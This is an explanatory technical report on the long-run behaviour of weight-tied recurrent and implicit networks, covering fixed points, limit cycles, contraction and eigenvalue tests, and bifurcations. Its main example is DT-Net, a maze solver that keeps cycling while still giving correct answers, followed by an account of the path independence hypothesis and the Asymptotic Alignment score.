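# Fixed points, limit cycles and other long-run behaviour of recurrent and implicit networks on problems harder than their training data

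## Networks that repeat one step, and where repetition can lead

Most neural networks pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent (or weight-tied) network instead applies a single learned step repeatedly to an internal vector of numbers, the latent state. Because every repetition uses the same weights, the network can run for any number of steps. Researchers have built such networks to solve mazes, compute parities of bit strings, fill in Sudoku grids and, more recently, model language. Networks whose repeated step is a stack of transformer layers are usually called "looped".

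Networks that repeat one step are appealing because hard problems often need more computation than easy ones, and these networks can do more computation without more weights. Whether the extra computation helps depends on how the latent state changes as the step repeats. The state may settle at one point, alternate between two points, move around a loop, drift slowly forever, or wander for a long time before settling. The mathematics of repeated maps, which is much older than these networks, provides names for these outcomes and some tests for predicting them.

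### The step, the readout and the problem

Write d for the problem, u(t) for the latent state after t repetitions, and T for the learned step. Then

u(t+1) = T(u(t), d),

and after some number K of repetitions a final part of the network, the readout P, turns the state into an answer, P(u(K)). Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, use this scheme for maze solvers, where d is a colour image of a maze and the answer is a black-and-white image with the path in white. The latent state may contain many more numbers than the answer does, so a whole family of states can share one readout. Training rewards the right answer. Unless the designer adds some further constraint, it exerts no pressure on which member of the family the state occupies, or on whether the state stays put once it is there.

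The problem d appears on the right-hand side at every repetition, which is called input injection or recall. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes "recall" networks, whose step depends on the current state and the initial input, from "autonomous" ones, whose step depends on the current state alone. An autonomous network receives the problem only through its starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that such a network therefore loses the problem if it reaches the same final state from every start, and can retain it only if the final state depends on the start. Input injection avoids this conflict because each problem has its own step, T(·, d), with its own fixed points.

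An implicit network, or equilibrium model, does away with the number K. Its output is P(u\*), where u\* solves the equation

u\* = T(u\*, d).

An implicit network can find u\* by repeating the step until the state stops changing, which makes it closely resemble a recurrent network. It can also use a root-finding routine such as Broyden's method, which aims to reach the solution sooner and need not follow the same sequence of states. Training needs the gradient of the solution with respect to the weights, which implicit differentiation can compute without storing the intermediate states. Anil and colleagues distinguish the two designs by the aim of the computation. An equilibrium model is designed to find a fixed point, while a recurrent network of fixed depth may or may not approach one.

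### Small mazes in training, large mazes in testing

Extrapolation here means solving problems harder than any in training, usually by running more repetitions. Mazes are the clearest example. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net, a recurrent network that an earlier group had trained only on 9×9 mazes. They used sizes up to 99×99, with 100 mazes at each size. With 3,000 repetitions, the network solved all of them, provided that the mazes differed from the training mazes only in size.

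A simple hand-written procedure for solving mazes without loops behaves in the same way. On each pass, it fills in every dead end, meaning every open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the finish. Filling a cell usually turns its neighbour into a dead end, so the procedure repeats the step. In a small maze, a few passes leave only the path from start to finish. A large maze has longer blind alleys and needs more passes, but the rule stays the same. Once only the path remains, the rule maps the maze to itself, so further passes change nothing.

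Much of the early work on these networks made the natural assumption that they succeed because their latent state converges to a fixed point, but accuracy on large mazes does not establish that it converges. Some recurrent networks also lose accuracy when they run for more repetitions than they need, a failure called overthinking.

### The possible long-run behaviours

The simplest way to measure movement is the residual, ‖u(t+1) − u(t)‖, the distance between consecutive latent states. The table shows how the state and the residual behave in each of the main cases, with a toy step for each.

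| Behaviour | Latent state | Residual | Toy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Comes to rest at a state that the step maps to itself | Falls to zero | x → (x + 1)/2, which ends at 1 |
| Two-point cycle | Alternates between two states | Constant and above zero | x → −1.5·tanh(x) |
| Closed loop | Circulates on a closed curve | Stays above zero | Rotation in the plane by a fixed angle, with the radius pulled towards 1 |
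| Drift | Keeps moving without settling or repeating | Stays above zero, or shrinks too slowly to stop the movement | x → x + 1 |
| Divergence | Runs away, by ever larger steps | Grows without limit | x → 2x |
| Chaos | Wanders irregularly within bounds | Irregular | x → 4x(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1 |

A limit cycle is a set of states that the network approaches and then keeps repeating, and the smallest is the two-point cycle. A closed loop is a slightly looser notion, since a state can move around a curve forever without landing on exactly the same point twice. Fixed points, cycles and loops can all be attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it.

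When a language model repeats a stack of several layers, the state changes within each repetition as it passes from layer to layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that if the whole block has reached a fixed point, every layer inside it has reached one too, and these points can differ from layer to layer. If the state is recorded after every layer, it traces the same circuit in each repetition, which the paper calls a "cyclic fixed point". This report classes that behaviour as a fixed point rather than a limit cycle, because the state does not change when it is recorded once per repetition.

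A shrinking residual is weaker evidence of settling than it looks, because x can keep drifting in ever smaller steps. Drift is easy to detect in the step x → x + 1, where the residual is always 1. It is harder to detect in the step x → x + 1/x. Starting from x = 1, after 10,000 repetitions x is about 141 and the residual has fallen to about 0.007, but the step has no fixed point and x grows without limit.

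Sensitivity to the starting value distinguishes chaos. Under x → 4x(1 − x), the gap between two starting values one millionth apart doubles on average at each step, so after about twenty steps the values are unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent measures this sensitivity as the average logarithm of the factor by which a tiny disturbance grows per step. Meijer (2019), in *Bifurcations of Maps*, gives the usual interpretation that a negative exponent indicates stability and a positive one chaos. This interpretation applies to long-run averages. A network can also show transient chaos, in which it follows a long, irregular path that is highly sensitive to the start but ends at a stable state. If the run is stopped early, transient chaos is hard to distinguish from lasting chaos.

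Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if its long-run behaviour is the same from every start, and they illustrate this with two of the steps above. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent because every start leads to 1. The rule x → x + 1 is not, because the value after 100 repetitions still depends on the initial value. The definition deliberately covers cycles, so a network that reaches the same limit cycle from every start is path independent even though its state keeps changing.

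### One number, repeated

A single example can carry most of the theory. Let the latent state be one number x, and let the step be

x → −a·tanh(x),

where tanh is the S-shaped function that is close to x near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. Let a play the part of the problem, injected at every repetition, and let the readout be x².

With a = 0.5 and a starting state of 0.5, the state moves through −0.231, 0.114 and −0.057 and settles at 0. The residual and the readout also go to 0.

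With a = 1.5 and the same start, the state runs through −0.693, 0.900, −1.074, 1.187 and −1.244, and eventually alternates between about +1.288 and −1.288. Any other nonzero start leads to the same pair. The residual settles near 2.576, the distance between the two points. The readout still settles at about 1.66, because squaring removes the sign.

So a constant answer can come from a state that never settles. A common stopping rule is to halt when the residual falls below some tolerance, but as Knutson and colleagues observe, a network on a two-point cycle will never meet that condition. Using topological measurements of the visited states, they found that DT-Net mostly ends on two-point cycles, including on mazes that it solves correctly. Whether the answer stays constant depends on the readout as much as on the state. If the readout in the toy example were x instead of x², the answer would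 change sign at every repetition, and the result would depend on whether the number of repetitions was odd or even.

### When settling is certain

A condition that guarantees settling has been known since 1922. Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that for every pair of states u and v

‖T(u, d) − T(v, d)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖.

A step with this property is a contraction: it brings any two states closer together by at least the factor L. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point u\*, and that repetition reaches it from every start, with

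‖u(t) − u\*‖ ≤ Lᵗ·‖u(0) − u\*‖.

Each residual is at most L times the previous one, with L < 1, so the sum of the residuals is finite and the state must converge to a fixed point. There cannot be two fixed points, because the step would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

The theorem also gives a bound on the error in terms of the residual. After each repetition, the remaining distance to u\* is at most L/(1 − L) times the latest residual. This bound equals the residual when L = 0.5 and is 99 times the residual when L = 0.99, so a network that barely contracts can have a small residual while it is still some distance from u\*. The theorem requires a single L below 1 that works for every pair of points. The rule x → x + 1/x, for x ≥ 1, has no such L. It brings any two points closer together, but by a factor that approaches 1 as x grows, and repeating it makes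 x grow without limit.

In the tanh example, the slope of the step never exceeds a in magnitude, so a = 0.5 gives a contraction with L = 0.5. At a = 1.5, the slope at zero is −1.5, so the theorem no longer applies.

For a network with many state variables, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of local slopes of each new state variable with respect to each old one. Anil and colleagues state that the step is a contraction if the Jacobian's singular values (the factors by which it can stretch a small displacement) stay below 1 over the whole domain. Some architectures guarantee convergence by design, but ordinary equilibrium models do not, and could easily represent steps that diverge. Researchers often don't enforce contraction, partly because it is unclear whether doing so reduces expressive power. Anil and colleagues find it interesting that unconstrained models so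 often learn path-independent solutions anyway.

A local version of the theorem applies when the step contracts only near a fixed point and the iteration starts close enough to it. *Solve the Loop* (2026) uses this version to relate looped language models to implicit ones. A looped model that repeats its step T times performs T rounds of fixed-point iteration, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as Lᵀ. If the assumption holds, running the loop for longer and solving the equation lead to the same state, but on harder problems it may not hold.

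### The eigenvalue test

Contraction everywhere is a strong condition. A weaker and more practical one is that a particular fixed point u\* attracts nearby states. Near u\*, a small disturbance e becomes approximately Je after one repetition, where J is the Jacobian at u\*. If all eigenvalues of J lie inside the unit circle in the complex plane, meaning that the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) is below 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue lies outside the circle, some disturbance grows.

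The spectral radius also determines how quickly disturbances shrink. At 0.5, a disturbance along the slowest direction falls to a thousandth of its size in about 10 repetitions, while at 0.99 this takes nearly 690. The test describes only long-run behaviour, so a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, but it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which takes several more repetitions to shrink back to its original size. In a nonlinear network, such temporary growth can carry the state out of the basin.

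The behaviour after an eigenvalue leaves the unit circle depends on where it crosses. A trained network's weights are fixed, so its eigenvalues move when the problem d changes, just as changing a moves them in the example.

The eigenvalue of −a·tanh(x) at zero is −a. When a rises past 1, the eigenvalue passes −1 and a two-point cycle appears around zero, widening as a grows. Mathematicians call this a period-doubling or flip bifurcation. It happens because each step overshoots the fixed point. UBC's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 18* (2023) points out that it has no counterpart in a continuous-time system with one variable, where the state would have to pass through the fixed point to reach the other side. Whether the cycle attracts depends on the next term in the expansion of the step. For tanh that term is +(a/3)x³, which pulls large excursions back, and the cycle is stable by Meijer's criterion.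 With sinh in place of tanh, the cubic term has the opposite sign. The step −a·sinh(x) has no stable cycle once a exceeds 1, and the state diverges. Even at a = 0.5, where zero passes the eigenvalue test, the test guarantees stability only for starts near zero. A start at 3 diverges because the basin ends near 2.18.

The tanh example never goes beyond a two-point cycle, however large a becomes, but other steps do. For the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), Meijer lists period doublings at r = 3, 3.449 and 3.544, which get closer together until chaos begins beyond about r = 3.57.

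A pair of complex eigenvalues can also leave the unit circle together. Disturbances then rotate as they grow, and if the higher-order terms limit that growth, the state typically settles onto a closed loop around the old fixed point (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation). Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, found this in a small network trained to decide the sign of a number and keep the decision after the evidence had gone. The eigenvalues crossed at 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, or about 42 repetitions per turn. For a narrow range of inputs beyond the crossing, the state kept moving but stayed bounded, and past that range it escaped.

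An eigenvalue can also leave the unit circle at +1, and then the fixed point typically meets an unstable one and both vanish (a fold). The state must move elsewhere, but it passes very slowly through the region where they were. Kim reduces this passage to x → x + gε + bx², where ε is the distance past the fold and g and b are constants of the network. With g = b = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the residual stays below 0.001 for about 250 consecutive repetitions, so a stopping rule with that tolerance would report convergence even though no fixed point exists.

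Kim's larger finding is that a network's accuracy does not show which case applies. All fifteen networks in the main sweep reached an accuracy of 1.000 on held-out data. Among ten that differed only in their random initial weights, five showed folds, one showed a complex crossing, one kept its fixed point over the whole range of inputs, and three had only a single resting state from the start. None came near −1. Kim acknowledges that this last result is about the small networks in the study, and DT-Net's two-point cycles are a reason not to generalise from it.

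The test requires finding the fixed point first, and running the network finds only the stable ones. The standard way to find the others predates all the models above. In *Opening the Black Box* (2012; published in *Neural Computation* in 2013), Sussillo and Barak studied recurrent networks that respond to inputs over time. They searched numerically for states that minimize half the squared speed, then examined the linear approximation around each. In a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory. Most of the others were saddles, stable in every direction but one, and the network passed through them when moving from one memory to another. The search also finds slow points, where the speed is small but not zero, and Sussillo and Barak argue that the linear approximation is often informative there too.

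### Making the state settle

If a network cycles, there is an easy way to stop it. Replace each new state by the average of the new state and the old one. In the tanh example the step becomes

x → ½x − ½a·tanh(x).

The averaged step has the same fixed points as the original, because averaging leaves a state unchanged exactly when the original step does. Their stability changes because each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 + λ)/2. At a = 1.5, the eigenvalue at zero moves from −1.5 to −0.25. The averaged step is a contraction with L = 0.5, so the state settles at 0 from every start. From +1.288 it gets there in one repetition, because 0 is the midpoint of the old cycle.

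The readout has changed from 1.66 to 0, with the same weights and the same problem, and the residual has gone to zero. A root finder applied to x = −1.5·tanh(x) would also return 0, the only solution. Anil and colleagues note that the equation u = T(u, d) admits unstable fixed points, which plain repetition would not reach. Which answer is correct depends on which one training rewarded, not on the mathematics. If training ran the plain step and read out 1.66, forcing convergence has broken the network.

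Something similar happens in trained reasoners. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) examined two puzzle-solving networks near their solutions. In the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, they found a component of the state that flips sign at each repetition while slowly shrinking. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, they found a slow spiral. Both delay settling, because the slow component keeps disturbing the rest of the state. When Park and Rusch removed the flipping component once, close to the solution, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model settled sooner and gave the same answer. When they suppressed it persistently, from before the answer had stabilised, performance fell, so the flipping evidently helped the network reach its answer, at least until that answer had stabilised.

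## A maze solver that cycles and still answers correctly

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, designed DT-Net to prevent overthinking, in which a network's answers deteriorate when it runs for much longer than in training. Earlier networks of this kind, trained on 9×9 mazes, could solve 13×13 mazes, but overthinking kept them from solving large mazes, which need long runs. Bansal and colleagues changed both the network and its training, and concluded that the improved network converges to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues later examined the network's latent state and found that it almost never converges to a fixed point, even though the network's answers are right.

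### Recall and the progressive loss

DT-Net's latent state holds 128 numbers for each pixel of the maze image. A convolutional layer, which computes each new value from a small patch of neighbouring pixels, produces the starting state. The network then repeatedly applies a block of four convolutional layers. The readout uses three more to convert the state into two scores per pixel, one for "on the path" and one for "off the path", and the larger score determines the pixel's colour.

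The change to the network, called recall, attaches the original image to the latent state at each repetition and uses one extra convolutional layer to map the combination back to the state's normal size. Without recall, the latent state is the network's only copy of the maze, and thousands of imperfect repetitions can corrupt it.

The change to training was the progressive loss. For each batch of mazes, with a maximum of 30 repetitions, training proceeds as follows:

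1. Draw a random number n from 0 to 29, and then a random number k from 1 to 30 − n.
2. Run the network for n repetitions without tracking gradients.
3. Treat the result as a new starting state, run k more repetitions, and score the answer. This score is the progressive loss, and its gradient passes through the last k repetitions only.
4. Run the network again from the beginning for all 30 repetitions and score that answer too.
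5. Combine the two scores and update the weights.

The combined loss is

L = (1 − α)·L(full run) + α·L(progressive),

with α = 0.01 for mazes. The network has to improve whatever half-finished state it receives. It also cannot learn tricks tied to a particular repetition, such as an operation that it performs only on the fifth, because it has no way to know how many repetitions came before.

Both loss terms depend only on the answer, so neither penalises movement of the latent state. A state that alternates between two points adds nothing to the loss if the readout is correct at both. A cycle that changed the answer would increase the loss, because n + k is sometimes odd and sometimes even, and the answer would be wrong in one of those cases. This training therefore probably discourages only cycles that change the answer, although Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

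On 59×59 mazes, networks without recall solved none. Networks with recall but no progressive loss solved 83% on average, and adding the progressive loss raised this to 97%. It also cut the spread between training runs from about 15 percentage points to less than 1. These averages leave out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy in training, about one in five of the recall networks. The best models solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and on 20 of the other 26 they got only one pixel wrong out of 166,464. One 801×801 maze took 20,000 repetitions to solve.

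Bansal and colleagues also ran networks for 50 repetitions on a 13×13 maze and then replaced the latent state with one from a different maze. The network with recall and the progressive loss then solved the original maze every time, in about 29 repetitions, compared with 22 from a normal start. Its final answer therefore depended on the injected problem and hardly at all on the state from which it resumed. Networks without recall never recovered.

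The claim about fixed points rested on a plot of the residual, which is the change in the state from one repetition to the next. The residual shrank in networks with recall and exploded in those without it. Bansal and colleagues read this as convergence, and concluded that their models need no stopping rule because they can run for any number of repetitions. But a residual can shrink a great deal and then level off above zero, and a low plateau would be easy to miss on a plot that also has to show an exploding residual.

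### Two points, or two loops

Knutson and colleagues ran the trained DT-Net for 3,400 repetitions on 100 mazes of each size. They discarded the first 3,000 states to give the network time to settle, and kept the last 400. The mazes differed from the training mazes only in size, so they had no loops and the start was a dead end.

On one 19×19 maze that DT-Net solved correctly, the residual held steady well above zero. A two-point cycle, a steady drift and a rotation by a fixed angle all give a constant residual, so Knutson and colleagues plotted the states along their top three principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The 400 states fell into two tight clusters, and the network alternated between them. On a 69×69 maze that DT-Net also solved correctly, the residual wavered around a value above zero, and the plot showed two separate loops. The state jumped from one loop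 to the other at each repetition while slowly moving around both, which Knutson and colleagues call a two-loop cycle.

Such pictures are hard to check for hundreds of mazes, and because they show only three dimensions, they can miss what happens in the others. Knutson and colleagues instead counted the behaviours using persistent Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a cloud of points. The method joins any two states that lie within some distance ε of each other and fills in the triangle wherever three states are all joined. B0 is the number of separate pieces, and B1 is the number of holes, meaning rings of joined points around an empty middle.

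Both numbers depend on ε. When ε is zero, 400 distinct states form 400 pieces. When ε exceeds the largest distance between any two states, they all merge into a single piece with no holes. The informative features persist over a wide range of ε between these extremes. Knutson and colleagues define a persistent Betti number as the number of features that last over a range of ε wider than a threshold.

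If 200 states lie within 0.01 of one point and another 200 lie within 0.01 of a second point 2.7 away, there are two pieces for every ε from about 0.02 to about 2.7, so B0 = 2. Neither cluster has a hole of any size, so B1 = 0. If 200 states are instead evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours join when ε reaches about 0.03, which closes the ring and creates a hole. The hole lasts until ε is about 1.7, when triangles become large enough to span the middle. Two such circles, far apart, give B0 = 2 and B1 = 2.

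A [B0, B1] pair of [1, 0] indicates a fixed point, [2, 0] a two-point cycle and [2, 2] a two-loop cycle. Counting holes (B1) alone would miss the two-point cycle, which has none.

A cloud of points doesn't record the order in which the network visited them, so [2, 0] shows only that the states occupy two places. The residual shows that the network alternates between them. A state drifting along a line would form one piece with no holes, just as a settled state does. To rule this out, Knutson and colleagues also require that the states they count as settled all lie within 0.01 of a point.

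The table gives the percentage of mazes with each pattern in the published version of the study.

| Network and pattern | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net, fixed point [1, 0] | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, one loop [1, 1] | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, two-point cycle [2, 0] | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| DT-Net, two pieces, one hole [2, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
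| DT-Net, two-loop cycle [2, 2] | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PI-Net, fixed point [1, 0] | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IT-Net, fixed point [1, 0] | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DT-Net cycled on most mazes even at its training size, and it settled on none of the 500 larger ones. The other two networks, PI-Net and IT-Net, are implicit, and both settled on every maze. Anil and colleagues built PI-Net and trained it from varied starting states and with varied amounts of computation to encourage path independence. Knutson and colleagues had trouble adapting PI-Net's code for training, so they trained IT-Net as a simpler implicit counterpart to DT-Net.

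The split between points and loops is less certain than DT-Net's failure to settle. In the first version, from October 2024, Knutson and colleagues found two-loop cycles on 25% of the 49×49 mazes, compared with 2% in the published version. A new sample of 100 mazes would be very unlikely to produce such a gap, so a measurement setting probably changed. The persistence threshold is an obvious candidate, since a small loop counts as a point when the threshold is high. In both versions, DT-Net did not settle for any maze of 19×19 or larger.

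### How large the cycles are

For the two mazes plotted in the first version, the two points are too far apart for the cycle to be little more than numerical noise. The residual lay between 2.2 and 3.2 on the 19×19 maze and between about 10.4 and 11.2 on the 69×69 maze, in both cases more than a hundred times the 0.01 allowed for a settled state.

Knutson and colleagues do not give the norm of the state vector, so the size of the cycle relative to the state is unknown, but the change per number can be estimated. The pixel count that Bansal and colleagues give for a 201×201 maze corresponds to two pixels per maze square and a three-pixel border. At that scale, the latent state holds about 248,000 numbers for a 19×19 maze and about 2.65 million for a 69×69 maze. If the movement were spread evenly, each number would change by roughly 0.005 per repetition on the smaller maze and 0.007 on the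 larger one. Most of the growth in the residual therefore comes from having more numbers to add up. If the movement were instead confined to a thousand of the numbers, each would change by nearly 0.1 on the smaller maze.

### A possible cause

An eigenvalue passing −1, as in the tanh example, would explain the two-point cycles, but this is an inference. Knutson and colleagues do not report the eigenvalues of DT-Net's Jacobian, and a two-point cycle can also exist far from any fixed point, where the local test does not apply.

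The pattern in the table fits this explanation, since the eigenvalues change from maze to maze. At 9×9, the eigenvalue would be on the stable side of −1 for some mazes and past −1 for most, while for larger mazes it would always be past −1. The rarer shapes also fit. A complex pair of eigenvalues leaving the unit circle would account for the single loops. If a complex pair left the unit circle for the step applied twice, each point of a two-point cycle would open into a separate loop.

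However, none of the small networks in Kim's study had an eigenvalue near −1. DT-Net's design may make such an eigenvalue easier to produce. If a step carries the old state forward and adds a correction, the correction has to contribute −2 times the disturbance to give an eigenvalue of −1. DT-Net first passes the old state through the recall layer, whose weights can flip its sign directly.

The averaging described in the previous section would test this explanation. If averaged steps bring DT-Net to a fixed point and the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue just below −1, the explanation is probably right. The test should also check whether the answer at that fixed point is still correct, since training never required the network to settle there.

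### Correct answers from a moving state

DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, even though its state kept changing. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59×59. Its state also settled on every 69×69 maze, but some of its answers there were wrong.

The comparison is not entirely fair to PI-Net. It searches for its fixed point with Broyden's method, which builds up an approximation to the inverse Jacobian, and Knutson and colleagues found that its accuracy depends heavily on the maximum rank allowed for that approximation. With a limit of 40, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Raising the limit to 1,000 helped a great deal but required storing up to 1,000 latent states. PI-Net's accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, which they take as a sign that it had converged by then. However, successive states would also stop changing if the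 solver stalled before reaching a solution, so some of the errors on large mazes may come from the solver rather than from the fixed point that PI-Net learned.

DT-Net's readout reduces 128 numbers per pixel to one of two colours, so, as Knutson and colleagues point out, the state only needs to enter the set of states that give the right answer and stay there. It can cycle between two points without changing the image if the points differ only in directions that don't affect the colour scores, or if the scores change but each pixel's higher score stays higher. In the second case, the cycle would still be visible in the scores.

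The hidden movement still keeps the residual high, so a stopping rule based on it never fires. IT-Net's training used a tolerance of 0.1, and DT-Net's residual on the 19×19 maze was more than twenty times that. With that tolerance, DT-Net would run until it exhausted its budget, long after it had found the path. An operator who treated failure to settle as a warning sign would get a false warning on every maze from 19×19 upwards.

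A better stopping rule could compare each state with the one two repetitions earlier. The distance between them goes to zero on a two-point cycle, but not on a two-loop cycle, where the state keeps advancing around each loop. Another option is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for some time. Bansal and colleagues pick a generous number of repetitions in advance, which also works for DT-Net on these mazes. They were wrong to expect the state to settle, but their policy only requires the answer to stop changing.

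Some training methods also assume that the network has reached a fixed point when they compute gradients. That assumption fails if the network cycles, and Knutson and colleagues note that designers who allow cycles would need to reconsider these methods.

### What DT-Net learned

DT-Net can solve mazes a hundred times larger in area than its training mazes, which suggests that it learned a general method. Knutson and colleagues tested this by changing the mazes in ways other than size.

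In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When it could have up to four, accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and from 100% to 94% for PI-Net. Both networks did worse as the number of open neighbours increased. Some wrong answers were off by a pixel or two, and others lacked large parts of the path. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, and further repetitions did not help.

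They also added loops by removing each interior wall with a small probability p. A 9×9 maze, which is a 5×5 grid of cells plus the walls between them, has 16 such walls, so with p = 0.04 nearly half of these mazes contain a loop. At 59×59 there are 841 walls, and even p = 0.01 makes a loop almost certain. Accuracy fell steeply as p rose from zero. Running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions did not improve its answers on these mazes, and the wrong answers still contained the loops.

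That error is characteristic of dead-end filling, the hand-written procedure from the previous section. Every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so none ever becomes a dead end, and the procedure stops with the loop intact. This is a spurious fixed point, a state of rest that gives a wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues wrote their own version of the procedure and compared it with DT-Net on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where both were wrong. PI-Net matched the procedure much less often, although its answers tended to look similar, with some stretches of path missing.

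Dead-end filling also solves loop-free mazes whose start has several neighbours, but DT-Net often fails on them. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned the procedure only approximately. Even when the outputs match, DT-Net's internal computation is not a plain copy of the hand-written procedure, because the procedure stops changing once it has finished, while DT-Net's latent state keeps alternating.

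We can therefore infer little about whether a network learned a correct algorithm from whether it settles. Dead-end filling always settles but is wrong on mazes with loops. PI-Net settles on every maze tested but makes mistakes on large ones. DT-Net cycles on mazes without loops but follows a procedure that is correct for them.

Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net and IT-Net on 9×9 mazes, some with loops. Even a small proportion of loops (p = 0.01) greatly improved accuracy across the full set of test mazes, particularly for DT-Net. But as the proportion rose, both networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify a procedure that matched their answers. The two networks generalised about equally well despite their different designs and training methods, which suggests that the training mazes mattered more than whether the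 network was recurrent or implicit.

### Whether the limit matters

In 2024, Knutson and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how convergence relates to accuracy or to robustness when the mazes change, and left open whether cycles are benign. In their March 2026 version, they report no correlation between the type of limit and accuracy, and conclude that the limit "doesn't seem to matter".

Part of this conclusion is secure, namely that a network does not have to settle to be reliable. DT-Net cycled on all 500 mazes from 19×19 to 59×59, and in the accuracy tests it made no errors on 100 mazes of each of those sizes. If the two samples are comparable, a cycling DT-Net's error rate on such mazes is very probably below 1%.

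The lack of correlation between the type of limit a network reaches and whether it answers correctly is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. On the mazes where Knutson and colleagues measured the dynamics, DT-Net reached different types of limit but was always right, while PI-Net always reached a fixed point but was sometimes wrong. Neither network could have shown a correlation, because one of the two quantities never varied. The remaining evidence is the comparison between the networks, which also differ in their training and in how they compute their final state.

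In the appendices, Knutson and colleagues give more detail on the failures with loops and with several neighbours at the start, but they report no latent dynamics for those mazes. DT-Net may cycle in the same way whether it is right or wrong. Its wrong answers may also come with larger cycles or cycles of a different shape, in which case the limit would help identify wrong answers.

The study also covers only one task and measures the long-run behaviour of only three networks. Two of these were the best performers from earlier papers, so networks that both cycled and failed were unlikely to be included. Kim's small networks differed only in their initial weights and reached the same accuracy with different dynamics, so another training run of DT-Net might settle instead of cycling.

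A further test would be most informative on 9×9 mazes whose start has several neighbours. DT-Net gets 28% of these mazes wrong, and its state settles on some 9×9 mazes and cycles on others, at least when the start is a dead end. Recording the same 400 states for each maze with several neighbours at the start would show whether wrong answers and cycles tend to occur together.

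## Prefix sums and mazes: the same limit from every starting state

DT-Net solves large mazes while its latent state cycles, so a network can extrapolate without settling to a fixed point. Two years before Knutson and colleagues measured those cycles, Anil and colleagues proposed a looser requirement, path independence, which allows a cycle as long as every starting state leads to the same one. They devised a score for this property, then trained networks in ways that raised or lowered it to test whether accuracy on harder problems changed with it.

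### The path independence hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, among networks that already fit their training data, path-independent ones will gain more accuracy from extra repetitions than those whose final state depends on the starting state.

The two toy steps from earlier show why this is plausible. If training always starts at 0 and runs for ten repetitions, the halving step x → (x + 1)/2 ends at 0.999 and the counting step x → x + 1 ends at 10, and a readout can learn to decode either value. A harder problem might require 1,000 repetitions. The halving step then ends at 1, where the readout still works, but the counting step ends at 1,000, far from any value in the readout's training. If something adds 0.5 to the state halfway through, the halving step halves that error at every later repetition, while the counting step keeps all of it.

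Anil and colleagues draw analogies to gradient descent and weather simulation. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function reaches the same minimum from any starting point, though it takes more steps if the bowl is badly stretched. A weather simulation's result depends on its initial conditions, and running it longer predicts the weather on a later day rather than improving the forecast for the same day.

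A path-independent network can still give wrong answers. For example, a network that reaches the same fixed state for every problem is path independent but useless, which is why the hypothesis covers only networks that fit the training data.

### Two tasks with adjustable difficulty

In the prefix-sum task, the network receives a string of bits and must output the parity of all the bits up to each position. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. The last output depends on every bit, but a convolutional step passes information only a short distance along the string, so longer strings need more repetitions. Anil and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of up to 256. They also trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested on mazes of up to 59×59.

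They trained many networks on each task to compare them. On prefix sums, they trained twelve networks with each method, one for each combination of two depths (6 or 32 repetitions), three learning rates, and training with or without weight normalisation, a rescaling of the weights that can stabilise training. Some methods used plain repetition and others used a root-finding solver.

### The Asymptotic Alignment score

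The score measures whether a network returns to the same final state when it starts from somewhere very different. For two problems d₁ and d₂, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on each problem from its usual start, normally the zero vector, and record the final states z₁ and z₂.
2. Swap them. Run the network on d₁ again, starting from z₂, and on d₂ again, starting from z₁.
3. For each problem, take the cosine similarity between the old final state u and the new one v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
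4. Average the results.

In practice Anil and colleagues used larger batches, with ten different starts for each problem. Bansal and colleagues had already tried a similar swap between mazes, but they checked the final answer, whereas this score compares the latent states.

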